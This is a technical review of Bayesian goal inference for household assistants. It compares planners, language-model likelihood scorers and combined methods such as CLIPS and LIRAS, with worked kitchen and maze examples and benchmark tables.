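Suppose a person is either focused (β = 3) or distracted (β = 0.5), with equal probability. At each step they choose between two actions whose costs differ by one unit. The third action is the lower-cost choice for tea and the higher-cost one for pasta. The prior is 0.15 for tea and 0.70 for pasta.

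| First two actions | Probability of β = 3 after them | Likelihood ratio of the third action, tea to pasta | Posterior odds, tea to pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both goals | 0.70 | 5.8 | 1.25 |
| Detours for both goals | 0.02 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| Either, with β fixed at 3 | – | 20.1 | 4.30 |

The first two actions carry no information about the goal, but they determine how much weight the assistant gives the third. After two efficient actions, the third makes tea more probable than pasta. After two detours, the assistant treats the third action as weak evidence, and pasta remains more probable because of the prior. If β were fixed at 3, tea would be more than four times as probable as pasta even after two detours.

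If the true goal is missing from the list, the estimate of β falls, and the posterior moves back towards the prior.

SIPS does part of this by keeping simulated people whose search budgets fit the behaviour, but it draws those budgets from a fixed distribution. Other systems fit the parameters to earlier data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) did so with 1,968 cursor movements whose targets were known. On 194 new movements, the fitted model identified the target in 74.6% of cases after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. This works well for a cursor, where a movement can be scored by little more than its angle to the target, but few developers have thousands of labelled examples of people working in a kitchen.

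People may also allow for mistakes in the actions they observe. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied a treasure hunt in which players could pay to watch another player. A planner-based model's predictions of how long players would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did, but players tended to watch slightly longer than predicted. The researchers suggest that players wanted to make sure the last move was not a mistake.

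### A language model as the scorer

When a language model supplies the likelihood, the programmer describes the situation, the goal and the person's beliefs in words. Beliefs matter because people act on what they think is true. Someone who wants wine may open a fridge that contains none, and a planner that assumes they know the fridge's contents would count this as evidence that they don't want wine.

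*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu et al., 2024) was the first widely used test of this approach. It has 134 videos of a simulated person searching a home for objects, with text descriptions, and 600 two-choice questions, half about goals and half about beliefs. In one type of goal question, the person opens a cabinet, looks inside and closes it without taking anything. The better answer is an object the person has not yet seen, since they would have taken anything they wanted from the cabinet.

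BIP-ALM (Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models) converts the video and text into symbols. A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,000 other simulated videos, then scores each action under each of the two answers. The same procedure generated the training and test videos, so the results show how well a language model can learn the habits of simulated people.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, extended the method to larger models. They multiply a large model's probability for each action by the ratio of a small model's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before. This transfers what the small model learned from the simulated homes without fine-tuning the large one. The table gives accuracy in percent when both video and text are available. Guessing would score 50.

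| Method | All questions | Goal questions | Closed a container without taking anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 88.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 44.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B as scorer, no fine-tuning | 69.4 | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 7B | 76.7 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 76.9 | 75.5 |

Fine-tuning mattered more than size. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.2%, well above the 405-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. Performance also stayed at about 80% when Zhang and colleagues moved the scenes to settings such as outer space or a medieval castle.

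The last column is the most worrying for an assistant. A score of 4% or 21% on a two-choice question means that the model consistently prefers the wrong answer, probably because it associates the person with the objects in the cabinet they just opened and gives too little weight to the fact that they took nothing. More observations of this kind would make the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. These language models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

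The benchmark gives no evidence about goal priors. Zhang and colleagues compare two goals with a formula that leaves out the prior, which amounts to giving both goals equal prior probability. According to the 2025 survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, BIP-ALM and its successor LIMP had also been tested only on multiple-choice questions, which supply the candidate goals. LIMP, which *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced for scenes with several people, replaces BIP-ALM's hand-designed symbols and fine-tuning with plain-language descriptions and prompts.

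Language-model scores can also be inconsistent. A model might estimate a 0.8 probability that someone who wants tea will fill the kettle next and, in a separate call, a 0.7 probability that they will take out a cup next, even though the probabilities of different next actions cannot sum to more than 1. In one example from Gusmão and colleagues, a model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood after one move because none of the goals mentioned the block in its new position. A planner would check whether the move made some goals easier to reach than others.

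### A language model that writes the planning model

A third approach uses the language model only to translate a description of the situation into a formal model, and a planner does the scoring. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to short texts about a game show in which Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. GPT-3.5 translates the text into code, and a planner computes the cost of each route for the Boltzmann rule. Each trophy's prior probability of being the goal is inversely proportional to its distance.

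In one story, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver one 3 steps south and the bronze one 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. The prior gives gold 0.48, silver 0.32 and bronze 0.19, but her actions outweigh it, because she would have stopped after three steps if she wanted silver. People and NIPE strongly favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver.

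Across 18 such stories, NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.927 with human participants' average ratings. The correlation was 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5, the model that wrote NIPE's code. GPT-4 did worst when a rule was unusual, for example when a key opened only doors of a different colour.

Ying and colleagues' 2025 system, LIRAS (language-informed rational agent synthesis), also works from images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small vision-language model, writes the environment's rules in PDDL and the person's possible goals and beliefs. It then reads each picture one grid square at a time. An extension of SIPS infers the goals and, where needed, beliefs or the costs of particular actions. LIRAS's version of the Boltzmann rule has no β.

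To test how much the planner contributes, the researchers also gave Gemini the finished formal model and had it answer directly. The table shows correlations with human ratings. For the maze tasks, the last column gives the correlation between the ratings of two halves of the participants, which is roughly the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

| Task | OpenAI o3, asked directly | LIRAS without the planner | LIRAS | Two halves of the participants |
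|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 | – |
| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 | – |
| Maze, one key per door | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Maze, two keys per door | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Maze, keys of a different colour | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Maze, two players | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

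The third column is the strongest evidence in this comparison because the language model had a complete formal description and still could not do the inference that the planner did. LIRAS's advantage over o3, a much larger reasoning model from 2025, is less consistent, and newer models may have narrowed it further. LIRAS's main strength was performing about equally well on every task. In one maze, people thought one gem was the most likely goal. When told that keys were reusable, they rated two gems about equally likely, and LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way.

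In this approach, the language model builds what people would otherwise build by hand, but it can still make mistakes. LIRAS repeats the writing step until the code runs, but code that runs can still describe the wrong rules. Ying and colleagues also had to list the available actions and the grid size in the prompt, and their method works only in worlds made of discrete squares, unlike a real kitchen, which has no grid or list of actions.

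### When the prior hides in the likelihood

A likelihood should depend on how well an action serves a goal, not on how common the goal is. A planner meets this condition because it assumes the goal before computing any costs, but a language model may not. If asked how well "wants to cook pasta" explains filling a kettle at seven in the evening, it may give a high score partly because cooking pasta at seven is common. The NIPE researchers mention a similar risk, that language models might favour gold trophies because people value gold more than silver.

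Suppose the model's score is P(a|g) P(g)^λ, where λ measures how much of the goal's popularity has leaked in. After n actions, the posterior is proportional to

P(g)^(1+λn) Π P(aₜ|g)

The prior should be counted once, but the leak counts it an extra λ times with every action. In the kitchen example, each action such as filling the kettle should divide the odds of pasta to tea by 2.67.

| Leak, λ | Odds of pasta to tea, prior | After one action | After two actions |
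|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 8.17 | 14.3 |

If the prior leaks into the likelihood at half strength, tea needs eight actions that favour it to overtake pasta, instead of two. With a full leak, actions that favour tea make pasta more probable. A full leak happens whenever the model returns the probability of the goal given the action instead of the probability of the action given the goal, which is an easy mistake to make when writing the prompt.

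*AutoToM* is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same language model to estimate every factor, including the goal prior and the action likelihood. It also adds mental variables and earlier time steps until the concentration of its posterior, minus a complexity penalty, is high enough. A leaked prior makes the posterior more concentrated, so the search could stop early with the wrong answer.

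The programmer can remove a leak of this form by rescaling the scores across actions instead of across goals. For each goal, the assistant asks the model to score every action the person could have taken, then divides each score by their sum. The goal's popularity multiplies all of these scores equally, so it cancels. Rescaling also makes the action probabilities for each goal sum to 1, even if the model gave two alternative actions 0.8 and 0.7. This method requires a list of possible actions and a score for each combination of goal and action, or 40 scores per step for four goals and ten actions.

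*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a related method in which a language model first generates the actions a person would probably take under each candidate goal, and a second step compares these with what the person did. This avoids asking the model directly which goal seems plausible, but the comparison can still be biased toward familiar goals.

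Before the assistant is used, the programmer can test for a leak by asking the model for the likelihood, under each goal, of an action that serves all the goals equally, such as switching on the kitchen light. If the score for pasta is several times the score for feeding the cat, the model is probably scoring how common the goals are.

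## Instructions as evidence: cooperative language-guided inverse planning

People who want help usually say something, and their words are evidence about their goal, just as their actions are. An assistant can use this evidence by adding the utterance likelihood P(u|g) to Bayes' rule. But people seldom name their goals. In the earlier example, an observer can connect "Could you get the milk?" with tea only by knowing that tea often involves milk. CLIPS, the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a plan to connect the words to the goal. For each possible goal, a planner works out what the person would want to do and what they would want the assistant to do. A language model then estimates how likely the person is to express part of that plan in those words.

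### From a goal to a sentence

The main test of CLIPS was a two-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems, the maze game described earlier. The person wants one of four coloured gems, and only the person knows which. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. Each key only opens doors of its own colour.

CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both players at once and expects the robot to do its share. This avoids an endless regress, in which the robot reasons about what the person expects the robot to believe about the person. For each gem, CLIPS models the person as follows:

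1. A planner estimates the cost of reaching the gem after each possible move by either player. The Boltzmann rule turns these costs into a joint policy π, which gives probabilities for both players' moves.
2. The person moves according to π and, at each turn, speaks with a fixed probability.
3. If the person speaks, the program runs π forward and keeps only the salient actions, which are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors.
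4. It draws a random subset of at most three salient actions. This subset is the command. The program replaces each object in it with a description, so "hand over Key 2" becomes "hand over a key that is red".
5. A language model reads the command, along with 18 examples of commands and matching sentences, and returns the probability of the sentence the person said.

Several commands could summarise the same plan, so CLIPS adds up their contributions:

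P(u|π) = Σ P(u|c) P(c|π)

The sum runs over the possible commands c. The language model supplies only P(u|c), and its input doesn't include which gem the plan leads to. This prevents mistakes like one made by GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed it a maze in which the person asked for the red key, it answered that the person probably wanted the red gem. In CLIPS, only the planner connects keys with gems, by working out which doors are in the way.

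### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

After each turn, CLIPS updates its belief about the goal and the plan together:

P(g, π | a, u, do(r)) ∝ P(g) P(π|g) Πₜ P(uₜ|sₜ, π) P(aₜ|sₜ, π)

Here sₜ is the state of the maze at turn t, aₜ is the person's action, uₜ is what they said, and r stands for the robot's actions. If the person says nothing, the utterance factor is the same for every plan and cancels. Each gem has many possible policies, because CLIPS considers 33 values of β and four assumptions about how hard each player finds each kind of work. Adding up the probabilities of a gem's policies gives the probability of that gem.

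Although π covers both players, the formula has no factor for how probable the robot's actions were under π. The robot chose those actions without knowing the person's plan, so they carry no information about it.

In the kitchen example, the odds of pasta to tea were 1.75 to 1 after the kettle. Suppose the joint plan for pasta has the assistant fetch a pan, while the plan for tea has it wait. The assistant is unsure and waits for three turns. If waiting has a probability of 0.1 per turn under pasta and 0.8 under tea, counting those turns as evidence would multiply the odds of tea by 512. The assistant would become almost certain that the person is making tea and needs no help, only because it has waited.

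The assistant can just as easily make the opposite error and count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose it fetches the pan on a guess, an action with a probability of 0.8 under pasta and 0.05 under tea. Counting this as evidence would raise the odds of pasta from 1.75 to 28, although the person has done nothing new. An assistant with a poor goal prior would act on the prior and then treat its own action as confirmation.

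The notation do(r) comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that r was set from outside the model, so r is not evidence about its usual causes. The robot's actions still change the state sₜ, and the person's response to the new state is evidence about their goal, as when the robot fetches a pan and the person puts it back in the cupboard.

An observer outside the team should treat both players' actions as evidence. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, the 2023 paper on which CLIPS builds, models such an observer watching a person and a robot follow a shared plan. When the robot in that study walks to the blue key, its movement is good evidence that the plan requires the key.

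### "Can you pass me the red key?"

In one test problem, the person asks for a red key when the maze contains three red keys. CLIPS infers that they want Key 2 so they can reach the yellow gem. The example below uses an invented layout and numbers to show how the update reaches such a conclusion.

Suppose the best plan for the yellow gem has the robot hand over Key 2, and the best plan for the red gem has it hand over Key 1. Both keys are red, so both plans produce the command "hand over a key that is red", and the language model assigns the sentence a probability of 0.04 given this command. The blue gem is behind two doors, and its plan requires a blue key and Key 3, which is also red. The person is equally likely to ask for the red key, the blue key or both. The sentence has probabilities of 0.04, 0.0001 and 0.002 under these commands, which average 0.014. The green gem requires only a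 green key, so the sentence has a probability of 0.0001.

Before speaking, the person took three steps to the right. The planner gives each step a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the yellow or green gem, 0.5 if it is the blue gem and 0.1 if it is the red gem. Each gem has a prior probability of 0.25.

| Gem | Keys the robot should pass | Likelihood of the sentence | Likelihood of the three steps | Posterior from words | Posterior from steps | Posterior from both |
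|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Key 2 | 0.040 | 0.216 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Red | Key 1 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue | Key 3, blue key | 0.014 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Green | Green key | 0.0001 | 0.216 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The words alone don't distinguish the yellow gem from the red one, and the steps alone don't distinguish yellow from green, but together they make yellow much more likely than either. The choice of key follows from the choice of gem, so the robot should pass Key 2 with probability 0.83 and Key 3 with probability 0.17. A robot that interpreted the sentence without considering goals would have no reason to prefer any of the three red keys.

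The evidence favours yellow over blue by 4.9 to 1, so the robot would bring Key 3 instead if the prior made blue more than 4.9 times as probable as yellow.

### What words and actions add to each other

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for Doors, Keys and Gems. In each, the person usually takes some actions and then gives a single instruction, which is often ambiguous or mentions only part of what they need. Another 25 problems use VirtualHome, a simulated household in which the person has one of 6 to 12 possible tasks, such as setting a table or gathering ingredients for a stew. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. For Doors, Keys and Gems, they also tested GPT-4V and had 100 people judge 15 problems each.

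| | Gems: probability of the true goal | Gems: correlation with people's goal judgements | VirtualHome: probability of the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – | – |
| Uniform prior, no evidence | 0.25 | – | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The standard errors for CLIPS and its two reduced versions are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance. In the gem game, the actions alone raised the probability of the true goal only from 0.25 to 0.31, but adding them to the words raised it from 0.55 to 0.74.

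In one VirtualHome problem, a person's actions and request together narrow down the goal more than either does alone. The person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The twelve possible tasks are to set the table for one, two, three or four people with plates alone, with plates and cutlery, or with plates, cutlery and bowls. Three plates fit the six tasks for three or four people, and the request fits the eight tasks that include cutlery. Only four tasks fit both. A person setting the table for four would probably have put out the fourth plate before asking, so the two tasks for three people, with or without bowls, are the most likely. The assistant can therefore infer that it should bring three forks and three knives, although the request doesn't specify a number.

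These figures depend on how the researchers wrote the problems. In the gem game they allowed only one instruction, because more would have made the goal trivial to infer. An instruction could be more or less valuable in a real home than in these tests. In some problems the evidence could not distinguish between goals, so even a perfect observer would average less than 1.00.

CLIPS's goal judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of the human participants' judgements, compared with 0.85 for the median participant. In one gem problem, CLIPS inferred the wrong goal because the person's actions were inefficient for the gem they wanted. GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence about newer models, since many of its errors came from misreading the picture.

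Every version of CLIPS started from a uniform prior over goals, so none of the gain came from the prior. A uniform prior is reasonable for coloured gems, since a language model has no basis for predicting which colour people want. VirtualHome would have been a better place to try an informative prior. Households probably set the table for two people more often than for one person with bowls, and a language model's prior might reflect this. The experiment can't show whether such a prior would have helped.

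Problem size also limits CLIPS, because it lists every goal and scores the sentence against every command that each plan allows. A plan with six salient actions has 41 subsets of up to three actions. With twelve salient actions and subsets of up to four, as in VirtualHome, there are 793 before the program discards unlikely combinations. The researchers also chose the salient actions by hand, and they expect the method to break down when there are too many goals and commands.

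The researchers wrote the actions and instructions for these tests, and a simulated person carried on from there. The human participants only watched animations and gave their judgements, and no real person asked CLIPS for help. Nobody can repeat the gem experiment exactly because it used curie, a model OpenAI shut down in January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected similar results from davinci-002, which they used for VirtualHome.

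### When an instruction helps most

The 2023 study shows how the value of an instruction changes over time. Its 20 scenes come from the same gem game, and the person gives the instruction at the start. Half of the 120 participants saw the instruction, and all of them guessed the goal at four or five points in each scene. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| | Start | Middle | End |
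|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

At the start, one sentence raised the model's probability for the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64. By the end, the players' actions had provided almost all of that information. A goal prior also has the most influence early, so it should matter most when the person hasn't spoken.

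The older model also treated the act of speaking as evidence. It assumed that people speak with probability 0.95 if their plan includes a job for the robot and 0.05 if it doesn't. Any instruction, whatever its content, is then 19-to-1 evidence for a goal that requires help. CLIPS replaced this assumption with a fixed probability of speaking. This seems safer for an assistant in a home, where people often keep struggling without asking for help.

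### Goals from open-ended conversation

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require the planner or list of goals that CLIPS needs. A language model asks questions, proposes goals as sentences and removes those that no longer fit. To score a goal, the method prompts an open-weight language model to play a person with that goal, then adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in what the real person said. "I'd like something sweet" should score higher for someone who wants cocoa than for someone who wants noodles.

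The method then divides each goal's score by the sum of the scores for all goals and calls the result the likelihood P(u|g). This is unusual, since a likelihood should sum to 1 over everything the person might have said, not over goals. But it does no harm to the posterior. Write L(g) for the raw score and Z for the sum of the scores over all goals. Then

(L(g)/Z) P(g) / Σ (L(g′)/Z) P(g′) = L(g) P(g) / Σ L(g′) P(g′)

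Z is the same for every goal, so it cancels. The next table shows this with the kitchen prior and invented scores for "Could you get the milk?"

| Goal | Prior | Raw score | Score divided by the sum | Posterior from either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook pasta | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.133 | 0.46 |
| Make tea | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Set the table | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
| Feed the cat | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.04 |

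The divided scores equal the posterior under a uniform prior. Using them as the posterior here would give tea 0.67 instead of 0.49. As far as the published algorithm shows, Ma and colleagues rank goals in each round by these scores alone, without carrying over a belief from the previous round. If so, each round starts from a uniform prior, and what the person said earlier matters only through its effect on the score of their latest sentence.

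Raw token probabilities have an advantage over the plausibility scores from the last section. For any given goal, a language model's probabilities for all possible texts sum to 1, so a goal can't make every sentence more probable just because it is common.

Dividing by the sum hides evidence that the true goal may be missing from the list, as in the hot-water bottle example. Ma and colleagues deal with this by adding an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person with no stated goal. When this hypothesis scores highest, the program requests new goals. If the candidates are cocoa and noodles, "I'd like something refreshing" should trigger this request. The idea is the same as reserving probability for "something else", but the language model supplies the likelihood, so the programmer doesn't have to guess it.

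The evidence for the method is mixed. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the program had to match the text of the correct answer to one of its four paraphrases among 20 candidates. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model got 94.4% right and a 70-billion-parameter one 88.3%. This mostly tests whether the model recognises a paraphrase. The researchers also simulated grocery shopping and household tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Human raters clearly preferred the full method to a version that asked a language model for the most likely goal, but did not rate it significantly better than a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation directly.

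A later paper by Ma, Qu and colleagues, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), replaces the utterance likelihood with comparisons. A language model judges from the conversation which of two candidate goals is more likely, and the program counts each candidate's wins and losses. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always picked the right answer when the list of candidates included paraphrases of it. Asking the model directly for the best candidate or for a distribution over candidates succeeded in 56 to 63% of cases. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, the comparison method fell to 33%, about the same as every alternative, because ranking can't identify the true goal if it isn't on the list.

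A win rate also isn't a probability. With four candidates and no ties, the win rates always sum to 2, and a goal that beats every rival gets 1.00 whether it is slightly or overwhelmingly more likely. An assistant can use win rates to rank goals, but it can't combine them with a planner's likelihoods or tell from them whether it is 60% or 95% sure of a goal.

### Speakers who do not plan their words

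Recent work has also combined words and actions without an exact planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, described earlier, uses both messages and placements of building pieces to update a single belief about the goal, starting from a uniform prior over four possible target shapes. With this inference, five graduate students and a robot finished a small structure in an average of 5.2 steps, versus 6.4 without it. The sample is too small to establish the gain, and the experiment did not test messages separately from actions.

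All these methods depend on their assumptions about the speaker. CLIPS assumes that people mention useful parts of a sensible plan. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on incomplete instructions, including some from a literal speaker who often did not mean what the context suggested. When feedback indicated that the contextual reading was probably a mistake, Claude still chose it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some people also keep to the contextual reading, but with less confidence, while others begin to guess.

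CLIPS infers β, which allows for careless actions, but it has no similar parameter for careless speech. Suppose the person in the invented maze wanted the green gem and said "red" by mistake. The sentence favours yellow over green by 400 to 1. The person then takes three more steps, each with a probability of 0.6 under green and 0.1 under yellow. Together these steps favour green by 216 to 1, so yellow is still ahead. If the assistant instead allows a 10% chance that a sentence is unrelated to the plan, and gives this sentence a probability of 0.01 in that case, the sentence favours yellow by only 34 to 1. After the same three steps, green is ahead by more than 6 to 1.

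This allowance matters more as instructions get worse. The CLIPS problems include ambiguous and partial instructions, but no mistaken ones. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) uses the same game with a language model as the assistant, and includes a warning in the prompt that an instruction may also be irrelevant or invalid.

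## Who should do the updating: the language model or explicit arithmetic

CLIPS takes one factor of Bayes' rule from a language model and does the multiplication in a program. A simpler assistant could describe the kitchen and the person's actions to a language model and ask how probable each goal is. The model would then supply the prior, evaluate the evidence and combine the two, and the assistant would see only the result. With explicit arithmetic, the assistant gets the prior from the model, gets the likelihoods from separate queries to the model or from a planner, and multiplies them in a few lines of code.

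A direct answer can give the evidence too little weight without anyone noticing. A developer can check this by asking for the probabilities once before the person acts and again afterwards. For two goals such as pasta and tea, the weight given to the evidence is

w = (log of the odds before − log of the odds after) / log r

where the odds are those of pasta to tea, and r is how many times more probable the action is under tea than under pasta. The weight is 1 if the model follows Bayes' rule and 0 if it ignores the action. In the kitchen example, the odds start at 4.67 and r is 2.67 for filling the kettle, so the odds should fall to 1.75. If the model instead answers 0.66 for pasta and 0.18 for tea, the odds have fallen only to 3.67, and w is about 0.25. At that weight, tea needs seven such actions to overtake pasta, instead of two.

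### Goal recognition with 10% to 100% of the actions

Gusmão and colleagues tested direct answers on 1,879 problems from four artificial planning domains. In Blocks World, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 candidate words. Campus has two candidate goals. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven, as does Dock-Worker Robots, where a complete plan takes about 52 actions. The researchers gave the models 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, chosen at random from the whole plan and kept in order.

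The comparison method counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks seen so far and returns the goal or goals with the highest score. The table gives accuracy in percent over all four domains.

| Actions shown | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
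| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them. GPT-5.4's accuracy dipped at 30% of the actions, then improved. GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, nearly matched landmark counting once it had seen every action. Qwen often returned an empty or garbled answer, so its scores show little about how it weighs evidence.

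An answer is the set of goals with the highest score, including ties, and it counts as correct if the set contains the true goal. Large sets therefore raise accuracy, especially when there is little evidence. Precision corrects for this by giving an answer 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the true goal, and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Goals returned, 10% of actions | Goals returned, 100% | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, 100% |
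|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |

With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS had much higher accuracy than landmark counting but much lower precision. The effect is clearest in Campus, where GPT-4o was 100% accurate at every level of evidence but returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals with 10% of the actions. GPT-5.4's dip has a similar cause. Between 10% and 30% of the actions, it cut its average set from 4.6 goals to 2.0, faster than the evidence justified.

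GPT-4o must have used some of the evidence, so Gusmão and colleagues' conclusion that it relies on prior knowledge and fails to integrate evidence is too strong. Its accuracy stayed level when its set shrank from 4.1 goals to 1.8, whereas dropping goals at random would have reduced accuracy from 44% to about 19%. GPT-4o did fail completely in the hardest domain. With every action of the dock-worker plans in the prompt, its sets contained the true goal 25% of the time, compared with 26% for random sets of the same size.

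The study also doesn't test the models before they see any actions, so it doesn't measure their priors. The candidate words in Blocks World differ in how common they are, and a language model could well favour some of them. Without measured priors, we can't tell whether GPT-4o stuck to a strong prior or had a weak prior and misread the actions.

The prompt omitted the fact that actions were missing, so some sequences appeared to contain impossible steps, such as picking up a block while already holding another. In one such problem, GPT-OSS labeled the sequence inconsistent and gave all 21 goals the same score, which the scoring rule counts as a correct answer. In a similar case, Qwen flagged the impossible step and gave no goal.

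The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, so that the models could not adjust their scores to fit a justification. This rule probably affected the models differently. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, far more than the answer needs, so it evidently reasoned at length before writing the scores. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 tokens and GPT-4o about 900, which leaves little room for reasoning beyond the answer. The difference between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may therefore be due more to how much each model reasoned than to how well it can weigh evidence. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o would do better if it reasoned first.

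They also report position bias, with all the models tending to neglect goals in the middle of the list and GPT-4o often favouring the first goal. They noticed this by reading the models' answers. They did not reorder the lists to measure the effect, and they ran each problem only once.

Some of the published explanations show how the updating went wrong. In one problem, GPT-5.4 saw every action of an agent that built a tower spelling CUT, and CUT was among the candidates. It chose CURT, reasoning that the agent was probably partway through a larger tower. But an agent that wanted CURT would have put the R on the T before adding the U, so a planner would have given the observed actions a low likelihood under CURT.

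GPT-OSS sometimes chose sensibly but gave probabilities that an assistant couldn't use. In two published examples, it counted how many of each goal's conditions already held and rescaled the counts to sum to one. A goal whose four conditions were all satisfied received a score of 0.11. An assistant that waits for a probability of 0.9 before helping would never act on such scores, even if they ranked the goals well.

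These results are for one prompt and one generation of models, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.5. They do show that a model's accuracy with little evidence is a very poor predictor of whether it will make use of additional evidence.

### Asking for likelihoods one goal at a time

LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning) is the method in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, by Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham. A language model supplies the hypotheses and likelihoods, and a program applies Bayes' rule. The model scores the available actions in a separate call for each hypothesis. The program then rescales the scores across actions, which also removes any influence of the prior on the likelihoods.

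In the first study, a person walks through connected rooms to one of three restaurants and can't see from the start whether the farther ones are open. He passes the Chinese restaurant and heads towards the Japanese one until he sees that it is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The natural inference is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about his tastes, and all methods started from a uniform prior over them. Over 10 runs, LAIP gave the natural inference an average probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly, below its 5% prior, and 11.9% when asked to carry out the steps within a single prompt. ReAct and Reflexion, two general-purpose methods that have a model reason and reflect in rounds, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%. Both shifted probability towards a preference for Chinese food, his final choice.

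When the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%. It put 41.8% on three hypotheses that fit weak or inconsistent tastes, compared with 12.6% in the direct answer.

This comparison changes several things at once, because LAIP uses different questions to the language model as well as doing the multiplication in code. The second study separates these changes by including a version in which the language model receives the prior and the full table of likelihoods and does the multiplication itself. It uses ten different walks and seven language models. The table gives each method's correlation with an exact Bayesian calculation, which assumes that the person nearly always takes the most efficient route to the restaurant he likes best.

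| Language model | Likelihoods from the model, multiplied in code | Likelihoods and multiplication by the model | All steps in one prompt | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
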